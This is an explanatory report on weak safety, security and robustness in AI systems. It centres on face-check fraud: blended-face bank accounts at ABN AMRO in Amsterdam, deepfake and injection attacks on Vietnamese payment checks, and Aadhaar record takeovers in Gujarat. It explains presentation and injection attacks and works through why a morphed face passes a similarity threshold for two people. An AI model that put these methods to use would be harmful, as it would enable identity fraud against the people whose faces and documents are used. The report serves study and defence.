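# Consequences of weak safety, security and robustness in AI systems: defeated face checks, decisions that flip, and networks that do not follow commands

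## What safety, security and robustness mean, and how a failure becomes harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes an input, such as a photograph, a typed question or the readings of a car's sensors, and infers an output from it, such as a prediction, a piece of text or a decision. Banks use these systems to check whether a new customer is the person in a passport photograph. Taxi companies use them to drive cars with nobody at the wheel, and patients type their symptoms into chatbots. When one of these systems fails, it can harm someone who never chose to use it, such as a person whose face was used to open someone else's bank account, or a pedestrian in front of a driverless car.

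An AI system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm in operation, whether or not anyone attacks it. It is secure if it withstands people who try to misuse or subvert it. It is robust if its decisions stay correct when its inputs or surroundings change.

A perturbation is a small change to an input that should not change the correct decision, such as grain in a photograph or a typing error in a question. If someone chooses the perturbation to make a model decide wrongly, for example by putting stickers on a road sign, the altered input is an adversarial example.

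### One door, three ways to fail

Suppose a small clinic installs a camera at its staff entrance, with a program that opens the door when it recognizes one of the forty employees. One evening a stranger holds a tablet up to the camera, playing a video of a nurse, and the door opens. He looks around, finds nobody and leaves. This is a security failure, because a deliberate trick defeated the system, but nobody was harmed. In January, low sun shines into the camera, and the program fails to recognize the real nurse three mornings in a row. Each time she rings the bell and a colleague lets her in. This is a robustness failure, which involved no attacker and delayed the nurse by a few minutes.

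Safety can fail even when nobody tricks the program and the light is perfect. The program requires a matching face both to enter the staff corridor and to leave it. If a fire breaks out, a patient who has wandered in cannot get out, because the program correctly finds that his face matches none of the forty faces it accepts.

One failure can also cause another. Tired of complaints about the January refusals, the manager has the installer make the program less strict. A woman who resembles the receptionist can now walk in, so a robustness problem has become a security problem. If she empties the medicine cupboard and a patient misses a dose that night, it has become a safety problem too. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns protecting the system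 itself from malicious outsiders. The paper explains that a security breach can, but need not, make the system harm the people around it, so security is often a precondition of safety.

### Where the definitions differ

Other sources define these terms differently, as their treatment of adversarial examples shows most clearly. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI risk management framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists adversarial examples among security concerns. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) also places them under cybersecurity and keeps "robustness" for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Machine-learning researchers mostly speak of adversarial robustness instead. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the literature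 commonly divides robustness into adversarial robustness, which concerns intentional manipulation, and natural robustness, which concerns changes that arise by themselves, such as noise in an image. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), discussing misuse under the same Article 15, uses "robustness" for a system that keeps working as intended while people try to get round its safeguards, which this report calls security. Under this report's definitions, an adversarial example exposes weak robustness, because a small change flipped the decision, and weak security, because somebody chose the change in order to flip it.

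Sources also differ in how they classify fallbacks, the arrangements that take over when a system cannot do its job. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a means to robustness. NIST treats the ability to shut a system down, or to have a person step in, as part of safety, and uses "resilience" for systems that "degrade safely and gracefully". *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) combines the terms as "technical robustness and safety", which includes both resistance to manipulation and safe recovery from failure. The German audit catalogue in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) groups safety with security and places robustness under reliability.

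These differences can affect laws and research funding. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" rules and assume the term covers attacks, while legislators take it to mean only accidents. The resulting law would omit security, though nobody had decided to leave it out. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems already excludes research on securing them against adversaries.

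Robustness is meaningful only when two things are specified, which Tamponi and colleagues call "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". At the clinic door, the decision to admit staff and refuse everyone else should stay stable despite changes that might include new glasses, a beard, a surgical mask and the January sun. If the door works with beards but fails with masks, a claim that it "is robust" is of very little use to the clinic. The international definition of safety that NIST adopts has a similar qualification. A safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions", so a system that meets this test by day may still be dangerous at night if the defined conditions do not include night.

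### How a face check decides

The door's program, like a bank's, takes a camera image of a face and converts the face into a list of numbers. It compares that list with one it stored earlier and computes a similarity score. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the program accepts the two faces as the same person's. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021) explain in *Biometrics* that two images of one person should produce very similar lists, and images of different people very different ones.

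In practice the two groups of scores overlap. A nurse in bad light may score lower against her own stored picture than a stranger who looks like her does. The program can therefore make a false match, where it treats two different people as the same person, or a false non-match, where it rejects someone whose face it has on file.

Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each employee first types a staff number, so the program compares their face with one stored face and gives a score from 0 to 100. The clinic records 1,000 attempts by employees and 1,000 by strangers who type an employee's number and show their own faces.

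| Threshold | Strangers let in (false matches) | Employees refused (false non-matches) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) |
| 75 | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| 90 | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |

At a threshold of 60, one stranger in twenty gets in. At 90 almost none do, but if staff use the door 200 times a day, it turns them away about 24 times, and before long somebody will prop it open. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, which changes who bears the mistakes. Only a better camera or a better model can reduce both, because it can separate the scores of staff and strangers more clearly.

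If the employees did not type a number, the program would have to compare each face with all forty on file, and a stranger would have forty chances of a false match instead of one. The problem grows with the number of faces on file. Jain and colleagues cite a NIST test of face searches in a collection of 12 million. When the program was set to allow one false alarm per thousand searches for people who were not in the collection, it missed 5.8% of the people who were in it. That figure dates from 2021 and is a poor guide to today's best systems, but reducing false alarms still means missing more of the people on file.

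An honest user's score also varies with pose, lighting, expression and age. According to Jain and colleagues, the performance of even the best face matchers began to fall once the two pictures were taken 10 to 12 years apart, and it fell faster for younger people. Many countries issue adult passports for ten years, so a bank that compares a customer with a passport photograph may be using a picture almost that old.

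### First proof, later log-in, and two kinds of attack

Banks use face checks for enrolment and authentication. At enrolment, when a new customer first proves his identity, he typically photographs an identity document and then his own face, and the bank compares the two. At authentication, which happens at each later log-in or payment, the bank compares the customer's face with the one on file.

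An impostor who defeats authentication gets into someone else's account, and the owner may notice missing money. Defeating enrolment lets him open a new account in another person's name, as fraudsters did when they opened bank accounts in Amsterdam with altered faces, and that person may not know the account exists. If the bank stores the impostor's picture as the reference, every later check will compare his face with his own picture and correctly find a match.

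The error rates in the table are for strangers who show their own faces, so they don't cover a fraudster who shows the face of the person he wants to impersonate. A good picture of the nurse scores about the same as the nurse herself, and a threshold high enough to reject the picture would reject her too. Qi and colleagues point out more generally that a fault that would be triggered by accident one time in a million may work every time for an attacker who controls the trigger. This is why averages over past attempts, which are a reasonable guide to accidents, are a poor guide to attacks.

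Face checks therefore usually include a liveness check, which tests whether a live person, rather than a picture or recording, is in front of the camera. Some liveness checks require the user to turn his head or blink. Others require no action and examine the image for signs of a fake, such as the flatness of paper or the glare of a screen. A system needs both a liveness check and a face match, because the match should reject a live stranger who passes the liveness check, and the liveness check should reject a photograph of the nurse that passes the match.

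Attackers try to defeat this defence in two ways. In a presentation attack, they show a fake to a genuine camera, as the man with the tablet did at the clinic. In an injection attack, they feed prepared images into the software in place of the camera's own. These may be deepfakes, which are images, videos or voices made or altered by machine learning to pass as a real person's. A liveness check that looks for the glare of a screen will find none in an injection attack, because no screen was held up to a camera. A deepfake that moves on request may also pass a check that asks the person to turn their head. To stop an injection attack, the bank has to establish that the images came from a real camera, which means checking the phone and the software more than the face.

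### When a machine does not follow a command

Many AI systems also depend on messages from people or computers elsewhere. Say the clinic has ten such doors, and a guard at a central desk can open them all with one button. She presses it, but one door stays shut. Perhaps the command never arrived because the network was down or too busy. Perhaps it arrived, but the door's controller had not processed it because the software had frozen or was still working through older messages. Or perhaps the controller processed the command but kept the door locked because it is programmed to do so while the burglar alarm is sounding.

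These three failures look the same to the guard but need different fixes. A second network link would help with a lost command but not with a frozen controller. If the door's own rule overrode the guard, every component worked as designed, and the mistake was ranking the rule above the person. All three failures take away the human intervention that NIST relies on when a system departs from its expected behaviour.

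The problem is harder for a driverless car, which cannot simply do nothing at fifty kilometres an hour. Its operator may employ remote assistance staff, who respond to the car's requests for help but do not steer it. If no response arrives, or the car cannot continue safely for some other reason, it enters what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Usually this means stopping at the roadside if the car can get there, and in the lane if it cannot. The risk is minimal compared with driving on, but the stop can still cause harm. One car stopped in a lane is a nuisance, but many at once can close a street to ambulances. This possibility should be taken seriously because Waymo's robotaxis stopped during a power cut in San Francisco.

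### From fault to harm

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has separate terms for a failure that causes harm and one that could. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept both definitions.

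Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property, so emptying someone's bank account is an incident even if nobody is physically hurt. They also include deliberate misuse, so fraud is covered. They class near misses as hazards. An incident is serious if, for example, someone dies, and it is a disaster if it disrupts the functioning of a community and may exceed the community's capacity to cope. The case of the man with the tablet who looked round the clinic and left was a hazard, but it would have been an incident if he had taken a laptop. A researcher who defeats a door's access check in a laboratory has shown at most a hazard.

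An incident or hazard label is only as reliable as the facts it is based on. The OECD keeps a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort news reports into the two classes and that the OECD does not independently verify the reports' contents. An entry in the monitor is therefore a reason to look for the police file, the court record or the investigators' report, but cannot replace them.

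A technical weakness usually leads to an incident in four steps: a fault, a wrong decision, a missing fallback and a harm. On a January morning at the clinic, the fault is a camera that cannot cope with low sun, and the wrong decision is to refuse the nurse. If there is a bell and a colleague to answer it, she is a few minutes late and the failure goes no further. If she is alone on the early shift and the door has no bell or key, there is no fallback, and the patient inside who needs her is harmed. In an attack, the fault is the weakness the attacker exploits, such as software that accepts images from any source. The missing fallback may be a bank employee who would have looked at the account before money moved through it.

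A fallback can also protect one group of people while putting another at risk. When the power fails, an electric lock must either release or hold. Installers sell both kinds, and call the first "fail-safe" and the second "fail-secure". A fail-safe lock lets patients out of a burning clinic, but it also lets a thief into the medicine cupboard. A fail-secure lock keeps the thief out but traps the patients.

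## Bank accounts opened with altered faces in Amsterdam

In 2025 a man from Amsterdam opened 47 accounts in other people's names at ABN AMRO, one of the largest banks in the Netherlands. He sent the bank altered pictures of faces and identity documents, and its online identity check accepted them. On 17 June 2026 the Amsterdam district court sentenced the man, then 34, to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank a little over €13,000. Security.NL, a Dutch computer security news site, quotes the judgment at length. The court counted 47 accounts, while the police and prosecutors had counted 46. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), which passes on a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS, dates all 47 to 2025.

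A year earlier, in April 2024, a Dutch member of parliament asked the finance minister about a news report that hackers were copying people's faces and stealing from their bank accounts. The minister answered in May that the incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (*Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën*, Tweede Kamer, 2024). His answer covered only that incident. The attackers in it went after existing accounts, as did fraudsters who attacked face checks on payments in Vietnam, whereas the man in Amsterdam attacked the checks for opening new accounts.

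### The flat on Marktplaats

New ABN AMRO customers can open an account on a phone without visiting a branch. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* describes how customers usually provide an identity document and a selfie, so the man needed other people's documents to pose as them.

He collected some of them by posing as the landlord of a flat in Amsterdam on Marktplaats, a Dutch site for classified advertisements. When people asked about the flat, he told them to send a copy of their identity document. Few probably found this odd, since prospective tenants often have to prove their identity and income.

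The police found 39 identity documents and photographs of bank cards on his phone. The court could not establish how he had obtained the documents that did not come from the advertisement, or the private data that he used with them. DutchNews.nl reports that he took some of the identity documents from social media, but according to Security.NL's account of the judgment, he took face photographs from social media profiles and an earlier data leak and put them on documents. The difference affects who is at risk, because far more people post their face online than their passport.

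### Three kinds of altered picture

In a check of this kind, the applicant supplies both pictures that the bank compares. The software can measure how closely the selfie resembles the photograph on the document, but it cannot establish from those pictures alone whether either shows the person named on the document. A fraudster can alter the selfie, the document or both until the two faces match. The court described three ways the man did this.

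| Picture he altered | What he did to it | What the bank's software then compared |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie | Blended his own face with the face on the document | A blended selfie with the document holder's photograph |
| Document (pasted photograph) | Put another existing photograph of the holder on it | The pasted photograph with the selfie he supplied |
| Document (blended photograph) | Replaced the photograph with a blend of his own face and the holder's | A blended photograph with the selfie he supplied |

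A pasted photograph would help a fraudster who knows someone's personal details but has no usable copy of their document. The fraudster can take a picture of the person from the internet and build a document around it.

According to the police, the man either changed the eyes, nose and mouth in the document photograph to resemble his own, or transferred those features from the document to a picture of himself. He left much of the rest of his face unchanged, which helped to convict him. The court found that the shape and width of the face, the hairstyle and the beard in the altered photographs were his. Investigators also recognized places in the background where he had stayed in Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands.

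A bank can avoid relying on the applicant for both pictures. Modern passports contain a chip that stores the holder's photograph with a digital signature from the issuing state, and many phones can read it. If someone changes the stored photograph, the signature no longer matches. The bank could compare the selfie with the photograph on the chip, which would expose a pasted or blended photograph in the document. This would not expose a selfie that the fraudster had blended to resemble the genuine photograph. For the account that started the investigation, the prosecution spoke of a "copy" of a passport, which would have no chip to read.

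### Why a blended face can match two people

The way face-matching programs measure similarity means that one picture can pass as two people who look nothing alike. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how.

The list of numbers that a program computes for each face defines an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Suppose the program scales every arrow to a length of 1, uses the cosine of the angle between two arrows as the similarity score, and accepts two faces as the same person's when they score at least 0.4. Identical arrows score 1, and arrows at a right angle score 0.

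Let *a* be the fraudster's arrow and *b* the arrow of the man whose passport he has. The two men look quite different, so their similarity is 0.1, far below the threshold. Now take the arrow that points exactly halfway between them. To find it, add the two arrows and scale the sum back to a length of 1:

m = (a + b) / ‖a + b‖

The squared length of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2. The similarity between the fraudster and the halfway arrow is therefore

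a · m = (1 + 0.1) / √2.2 = √((1 + 0.1) / 2) ≈ 0.74

The similarity between the passport holder and the halfway arrow is the same. Both are well above 0.4, so the program would accept the blended face as either man's, although it would not mistake one man for the other. The two men's similarity of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees between their arrows, so the halfway arrow is only about 42 degrees from each.

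The fraudster does not need to hit the halfway point precisely. If he mixes the two arrows in other proportions, the scores change as follows.

| Share of the passport holder in the mix | Similarity to the fraudster | Similarity to the passport holder | Accepted as both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.10 | No |
| 20% | 0.97 | 0.33 | No |
| 30% | 0.93 | 0.47 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.74 | Yes |
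| 70% | 0.47 | 0.93 | Yes |

With these numbers, any mix between roughly a quarter and three quarters would pass as both men.

The calculation makes the fraud look easier than it is, because it blends arrows, while a fraudster has to blend photographs. A photograph halfway between two faces need not produce an arrow halfway between their arrows. Blending may leave a double outline round the jaw or create a nose that neither man has, and the new arrow may then point partly in a direction unrelated to either man's. If it tilts 45 degrees away from the plane containing the two men's arrows, an even blend scores 0.52 against each man and still passes. At 60 degrees it scores 0.37 and fails. The calculation therefore shows how one picture can match two people, but not how often a blended photograph would pass a bank's check.

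A threshold above 0.74 would reject even the perfect halfway blend, but at the usual price of refusing more honest customers.

A fraudster who only had to match the passport once would do better with an unaltered picture of its holder, which should match more closely than any blend. A blend is useful when his own face must match too, for instance at a later log-in that compares him with the selfie. He may also have filmed himself and used software to lay another man's features over his own. Either would explain the blends, but the quoted parts of the judgment do not say which happened.

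### From a woman's passport to a conviction

In May 2025 ABN AMRO began investigating after what prosecutors called an "internal signal". According to Security.NL's report on the prosecution's case, someone had opened an account with a copy of a woman's passport and a selfie of a man. The bank then went to the police.

The account already existed by then, so the identity check had accepted this pair of pictures. An employee who saw them side by side would probably have questioned the match. A face-matching program compares only two lists of numbers, so if the man had blended enough of the woman's features into his selfie, the similarity score could have passed the threshold even though the picture still plainly showed a man. Whatever the cause, no other check at the bank caught the mismatch before the account opened. The press reports do not date the individual accounts, so it is unclear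 how many of the 47 he opened after the bank had become suspicious.

The police arrested him in December 2025. His phone held pictures of the identity documents of about half the victims named in the bank's complaints, along with e-mail addresses used to open the accounts. In a WhatsApp conversation he discussed how to open an account with another person's identity, apply for credit cards and order phones. Investigators also found a description of how to bypass Jumio, a commercial identity-verification platform that uses AI, and questions he had asked ChatGPT about evading banks' identity checks. This evidence does not establish that ABN AMRO used Jumio.

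At the hearing in March 2026, the man said he had known nothing about the deepfakes. He told the court that he had taken a job making AI-generated TikTok videos at home, and that another person had taken over his computer remotely and produced the images. According to *Yapay zeka kullanarak 46 sahte banka hesabı açtı*, a report on the hearing in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, he said the screen had gone dark and the camera had switched on about ten times. He admitted making illegal transfers because he was short of money.

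The man said in a written statement that he had learned of the crimes only at the end of September 2025. At the hearing, he said he had downloaded the files on his phone through Telegram after 28 September. If this was true, the files did not show that he had knowingly taken part in anything earlier. The court had planned to give its verdict on 31 March. Instead, Security.NL reported, it issued an interim ruling that gave the prosecutor up to three months to find out when and how the files had reached the phone. The man stayed in custody.

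The court convicted him in June. By then he no longer denied being the person in the photographs in the case file. The judges found that he had fraudulently opened accounts over a long period, using manipulated pictures of himself or of others so that the system would accept them. When sentencing him, they considered his convictions for property crimes in 2022 and 2023.

He may not have worked alone. On 28 October 2026 the police arrested a 38-year-old man from Almere, whom prosecutors suspect of defrauding the same bank, forging identity documents, handling stolen personal data and laundering money. Blik op Nieuws' *Man (38) verdacht van oplichting bank blijft langer vastzitten* reports that the Amsterdam court extended his detention by 30 days. No court has yet ruled on these accusations.

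### Who paid for it

The court found that several people were victims of identity fraud and that the accounts had made other crimes possible, including bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a number of people lost money. Criminals also used the accounts to withdraw cash and, according to the prosecution, to launder money.

In bank-helpdesk fraud, the caller pretends to work for the victim's bank. Security.NL's *Op heterdaad aangehouden bankhelpdeskfraudeur krijgt twee jaar cel* describes an unrelated Dutch case in which a 23-year-old man phoned people, frightened them and persuaded them to transfer money to an account he controlled. He had some of them install software that let him take over their computers, and sent someone to collect bank cards from other victims' homes. The police found about 12,000 lines of contact details on his laptop. The court ordered him to pay more than €35,000 to three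 banks and some of his victims.

A caller like this needs an account to receive the money. If he uses one in his own name, the first complaint leads the police to him. If he uses one opened with an altered face, it leads them to somebody who once answered an advertisement for a flat, and by the time they discover the mistake, an accomplice may have withdrawn the money at a cash machine. A single wrong decision by ABN AMRO's software can therefore harm two people, even if neither is a customer of the bank. One loses savings, and the other may have to explain to a bank or the police why the money arrived in an account in their name.

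The bank's loss is the only one with a published figure. In March prosecutors asked for €6,240 on its behalf, and in June the court awarded €13,000, or less than €300 for each of the 47 accounts. This figure is a poor measure of the whole harm, since it leaves out what the callers' victims lost and the time people spent clearing their names. Much of the harm falls on others, which may help explain why a bank would accept some risk of this kind in exchange for quick enrolment.

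### What a liveness check could have caught

Two companies that sell identity checks, iProov and Regula, wrote about the case in April 2026, before the verdict. iProov (2026) argues that a liveness check would have flagged the selfies. In *The ABN AMRO Bank Case*, Patishman (2026), a Regula executive, writes that companies worry too much about wholly synthetic faces, when fraud at enrolment usually involves real documents and real people, altered just enough to pass weak controls. The judgment later supported him on this point, as the man had made his pictures from real faces.

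iProov's claim goes further than the court did. In the passages that Security.NL quotes, the judges found that manipulated images had deceived the bank's checks. They made no finding there that the bank lacked a liveness check or that one would have stopped him. The prosecution's account even gives some reason to think that the bank did test for movement, because it mentions false videos with forged facial features, and a fraudster has little reason to make a video if a still picture will do.

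The prosecutors also said that false biometric data had been "injected" into a system. If they meant an injection attack in the technical sense, a liveness check that only looks for paper or a screen would have missed it. But they may have used the word loosely, to mean submitting any false picture.

How much a liveness check could have helped also depends on which picture the man altered. A good check might have caught a blended selfie, particularly if it could also detect injected images. It would have been of little use against a blended document photograph. If the passport photograph contained enough of his own face, he could take an unaltered selfie with a real camera and pass every test of it, because he would be present and his face would match the document. Only a test of the document could expose the fraud. So even if iProov is right about the selfies, a liveness check would have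 removed only part of the vulnerability.

iProov refers to two standards that deal with injection attacks. NIST SP 800-63-4, the digital identity guidelines of the US standards institute, calls for organizations that verify people remotely to guard against injected and forged images, for instance by checking that a picture comes from a genuine camera. CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification, sets out how a laboratory should test whether a product detects injected biometric data. The NIST guidelines tell an organization what to defend against, while the European specification helps a buyer find out whether a defence works.

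Neither is a guarantee. NIST wrote its guidelines for US government services, so they do not bind a Dutch bank, and the European specification is voluntary. A laboratory can only try the attacks it knows about, and a fraudster can look for others. Still, a bank learns more from such a test than from a supplier's assurance that its product stops deepfakes.

### Hong Kong, Murcia and the problem of counting

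Nobody has published how many applications the bank refused in the Amsterdam case, so the 47 accounts do not show how often its check worked. A case in Hong Kong gives a better idea. In April 2025, police there described a ring that had used 21 stolen identity cards to make 44 applications for bank accounts, about 30 of which succeeded.

That is a success rate of roughly two in three. The ring obtained more accounts than it had cards, so at least some of the stolen identities yielded more than one account. The rate may not be typical of such frauds, because the police hear mainly about rings that have had some success and may never learn of those that fail at every attempt. But the case does show that a group with a small number of stolen cards could get through repeatedly.

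In Murcia, in south-eastern Spain, an arrest in 2026 followed 38 attempts under 30 identities. A lag in the video exposed the fraud. Software that changes a face in live video has to process each frame before sending it, so a delay can be a sign that someone is using it. The sign is weak by itself because poor internet connections also cause delays, and it will probably become weaker as computers get faster. In Amsterdam, the clue was a man's face beside a woman's passport, which an attentive employee would have noticed however fast the computer was.

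Companies that sell protection report much larger numbers. Group-IB, a cybersecurity company, counted 8,065 attempts at a single institution. This is not comparable with the court's 47, which is a count of accounts, because one fraudster can make hundreds of attempts. The company's count also depends on what its software classifies as an attack, so it includes any false alarms and omits any fakes the software missed. It is some evidence that attempts are common, but gives little indication of how many people they harmed.

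Totals for "deepfake fraud" may also include cases in which a criminal clones a manager's voice and persuades an employee to transfer money. In those cases the criminal deceives a person and no AI system makes a wrong decision, whereas in Amsterdam the bank's own software accepted the false face.

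## Stolen faces in bank payments and national identity records: Vietnam and Gujarat

Since 1 July 2024, anyone in Vietnam who wants to send more than 10 million dong (about $400) from a banking app has had to show their face to the phone. The rule also applies once a customer's transfers for the day pass 20 million dong, which makes it harder to avoid the check by splitting a large sum into small ones. Unlike the enrolment check in Amsterdam, this check is repeated for every large payment.

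The State Bank of Vietnam, the country's central bank, wanted to ensure that the person paying owned the account. According to Deposit Insurance of Vietnam's *Giảm 50% số vụ việc khách hàng bị lừa đảo mất tiền*, this was meant to protect customers from theft and discourage people from renting out or selling their accounts. Deposit Insurance of Vietnam's *Tội phạm công nghệ cao vẫn diễn biến phức tạp* describes one ring in this trade, in Binh Duong province, that created more than 20,000 accounts a month and sold most of them to criminals such as online fraudsters and gambling operators.

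The State Bank of Vietnam told banks to compare customers' faces with the data on the chip in their national identity cards. This removes a weakness that the man in Amsterdam exploited, because the customer no longer supplies both pictures. Its *Implementing solutions for safety and security in online and banking card payment* records that the head of its payment department asked banks for countermeasures against deepfakes in June 2024, before the rule began.

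### Accounts rented out with a face

On 30 May 2025 police in the northern province of Thai Binh announced charges against 21 people over a gambling website with more than a million player accounts. According to Việt Nam News' *Police dismantle large-scale gambling ring using AI for money laundering* (2025), the ring paid people in Vietnam to open bank accounts, where gamblers deposited their stakes. A ringleader in Taiwan then used banking apps to move the money between accounts and hide its origin. Large transfers required a check of the account holder's face, so the ring supplied AI-generated videos of it, and the banks' software accepted them.

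The police estimated that the ring laundered more than 200 billion dong a month. Moving that much in sums below 10 million dong would have taken over 20,000 transfers a month, which probably explains why the ring made videos. The estimated total from September 2024 to April 2025 was more than 1 trillion dong ($39.2 million). VOV's *First AI-driven gambling ring worth over VND1 trillion busted in Vietnam* gives that figure as the amount gambled, so it may not be the amount laundered.

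Biometric Update's *Vietnam police catch ring using biometric face spoof to launder $39M* reports a similar case with 14 arrests, a different province and 1,000 frozen accounts, compared with more than 500 in Việt Nam News. This may be the same ring or a related one. According to Biometric Update, each hired account holder gave the gang a 30-second video of their own face, which the gang used to make the fakes.

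If so, the account holders had rented out their faces, and nobody had stolen them. The bank was right about whose account it was, but the face check failed at its other purpose of stopping one person from using an account in another's name.

### A photograph instead of the camera

In June 2026 police in Thanh Hoa province charged eight people in a case involving more than 1,000 bank accounts. CafeF's *Bắt đối tượng Nguyễn Tiến Đạt (SN 2004)*, which credits the Ministry of Public Security's website, reports that the ring bought accounts from September 2025 and resold them at a profit. The ring also sold or rented out accounts with software that defeated the face check. When a bank asked for a live scan, the software carried out an injection attack, blocking the phone's camera and supplying a portrait of the account holder from the phone's picture library.

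A still portrait should fail any liveness check that requires a blink or a turn of the head, so either these banks did not require movement or the software did more than the police have described.

A language model wrote the OECD monitor's entry on this case, *AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam*, which attributes the crime to AI-enabled spoofing software and describes significant financial theft. The police mention stored photographs, not AI-made faces, and bank accounts that the ring seems mostly to have bought. It isn't clear how many account owners were unwilling. Tiền Phong's *Thủ đoạn 'qua mặt' sinh trắc học* calls the people whose phones were manipulated victims, but also describes a trade in accounts. The OECD entry gives the wrong reason for calling this an AI incident, but the case can still count as one because a bank's face check made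 the wrong decisions.

In an earlier case in Hanoi, between 7 and 10 March 2026, criminals took control of 16 people's phone numbers without their consent, got into their bank accounts and stole more than 14 billion dong, an average of about 875 million dong ($33,000) per victim. An ninh Thủ đô's *Đảm bảo an toàn tài sản của người dân, doanh nghiệp* reports that a bank alerted the police, who found that the thieves had used software to get past the face check.

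The police traced some of the equipment to a group that sold phones with such software preinstalled. Its alleged leader, who was 21, had bought the source code from a foreigner and adapted it with AI tools, according to VTC News' *Mua bán phần mềm vượt dữ liệu sinh trắc học*. Police charged nine people from this group and another like it. The two groups mainly supplied other gangs, which could then defeat face checks without knowing how they work.

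### One changed phone number in Gujarat

India gives its residents a national identity number, Aadhaar. Each number is linked to a record that holds biometric data, such as the person's face and fingerprints, and usually a phone number. Many services rely on this record. For example, a bank or lender can confirm a customer's identity by having a one-time code sent to that phone number.

In 2026, police in the western state of Gujarat arrested four men whom they accuse of taking over people's Aadhaar records. According to NDTV's *Gemini To Meta*, the gang acquired victims' data and used Google's Gemini and Meta AI, both widely available AI assistants, to make videos in which the victims' faces blinked. They then used official equipment from a Common Service Center, a local office where Indians deal with government paperwork. For the face scan, they held up a screen showing the video. The blink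 was enough for this presentation attack to pass the liveness check.

After passing the check, the gang replaced the phone number in a victim's record with one of their own, so one-time codes meant for the victim went to the gang's phones. They used these codes to get into DigiLocker, the government's online store for personal documents, and to open accounts at several banks. They also took out personal loans from at least three lenders, leaving the victims with the debts.

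The software wrongly accepted a face only once. After that, each bank and lender could follow its procedure correctly and still be deceived, because the code had gone to the number on record. A second check is useful only if it can fail independently of the first, and here the face check determined which phone number received the code.

An example with invented numbers shows what a shared face check changes. Suppose a fraudster has a 5% chance of passing any face check, and his victim could use five services. Either each service runs its own check, with independent results, or all five rely on one central check.

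| | Five separate checks | One shared check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he gets into at least one service | 23% | 5% |
| Chance that he gets into all five | About 1 in 3 million | 5% |
| Average number of services he gets into | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Sharing the check makes a break-in less likely but much worse, since the victim loses everything at once. The average damage does not rise. A central authority may also be able to afford a better check than a small lender could. But a fraudster who can get into five services with one video will work harder on that video and try more often, so the 5% may rise.

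A shared identity system therefore needs its strictest checks on changes to the record itself. If the system had sent a message to the old number and waited a few days before accepting the new one, victims would have had a chance to object. The delay would be a problem for people who have lost their phone and need the change quickly.

NDTV does not give the number of victims or a total for the loans, and so far the accusations come from the police. The case shows how far the effects of one false acceptance can spread, but not how common such attacks are.

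### What the Home Ministry told people to do

On 10 June 2026 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the Home Ministry, warned banks and the public about deepfakes that defeat face checks. ETV Bharat's *AI-Generated Deepfake Being Used To Bypass KYC, Facial Authentication* (2026) reports that, according to the centre, fraudsters find people through job portals, dating sites or social media and draw them into a video call. During the call they record the victim blinking, speaking and turning their head. They then use AI tools to make a moving copy of the face from the recording.

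The centre urged banks to add deepfake detection when they enrol customers. It told the public to lock their biometric records where they can, watch for unauthorized logins and report fraud immediately so that banks can freeze the money before it is moved. It also advised people to call their phone company if they suddenly lose signal, because a criminal may have moved their number to another SIM card.

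The advice about lost signals might have helped the victims in Hanoi, whose phone numbers the thieves had taken over. It would probably not have helped those in Gujarat, because the gang there instead changed the phone number listed in their Aadhaar records, so their phones would have kept working.

### Did the checks reduce fraud?

One argument for face checks is that passwords and one-time codes are easy to steal. A caller can talk someone into reading them out, but cannot get a face over an ordinary phone call. Even a face check that a skilled gang can defeat will stop a thief who has only a stolen phone and its passcode.

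Supporters of Vietnam's rule can also cite Biometric Update's report that "fraudulent accounts" fell by 72% after the checks began. The figure comes from reports that banks and other credit institutions made to the State Bank. It counts accounts that received money from fraud and compares August 2024 with the monthly average for January to July, according to Bizhub's *Fraudulent accounts drop by 72 per cent after biometric authentication campaign* (2024). Over the same period, the number of customers who lost money to scams fell by about half.

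A 72% fall is hard to dismiss, particularly as the number of daily transactions barely changed. The comparison may even understate the fall, since the average includes July, when the rule already applied. But it covers only August 2024, just after criminals had lost a familiar method and before they had much time to find another. Police say the Thai Binh ring began laundering money the following month.

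Later fraud totals do not settle the matter. A police official at the State Bank's June 2024 conference put the damage from online fraud in 2023 at up to 390 trillion dong. VietNamNet's *Vietnam arrests more than 200 foreigners linked to online scams* (2026) gives the Ministry of Public Security's figures for the first half of 2026 as 959 cases and losses of about 1.5 trillion dong. Fraud is very unlikely to have fallen by 99%, so the two totals almost certainly count different things.

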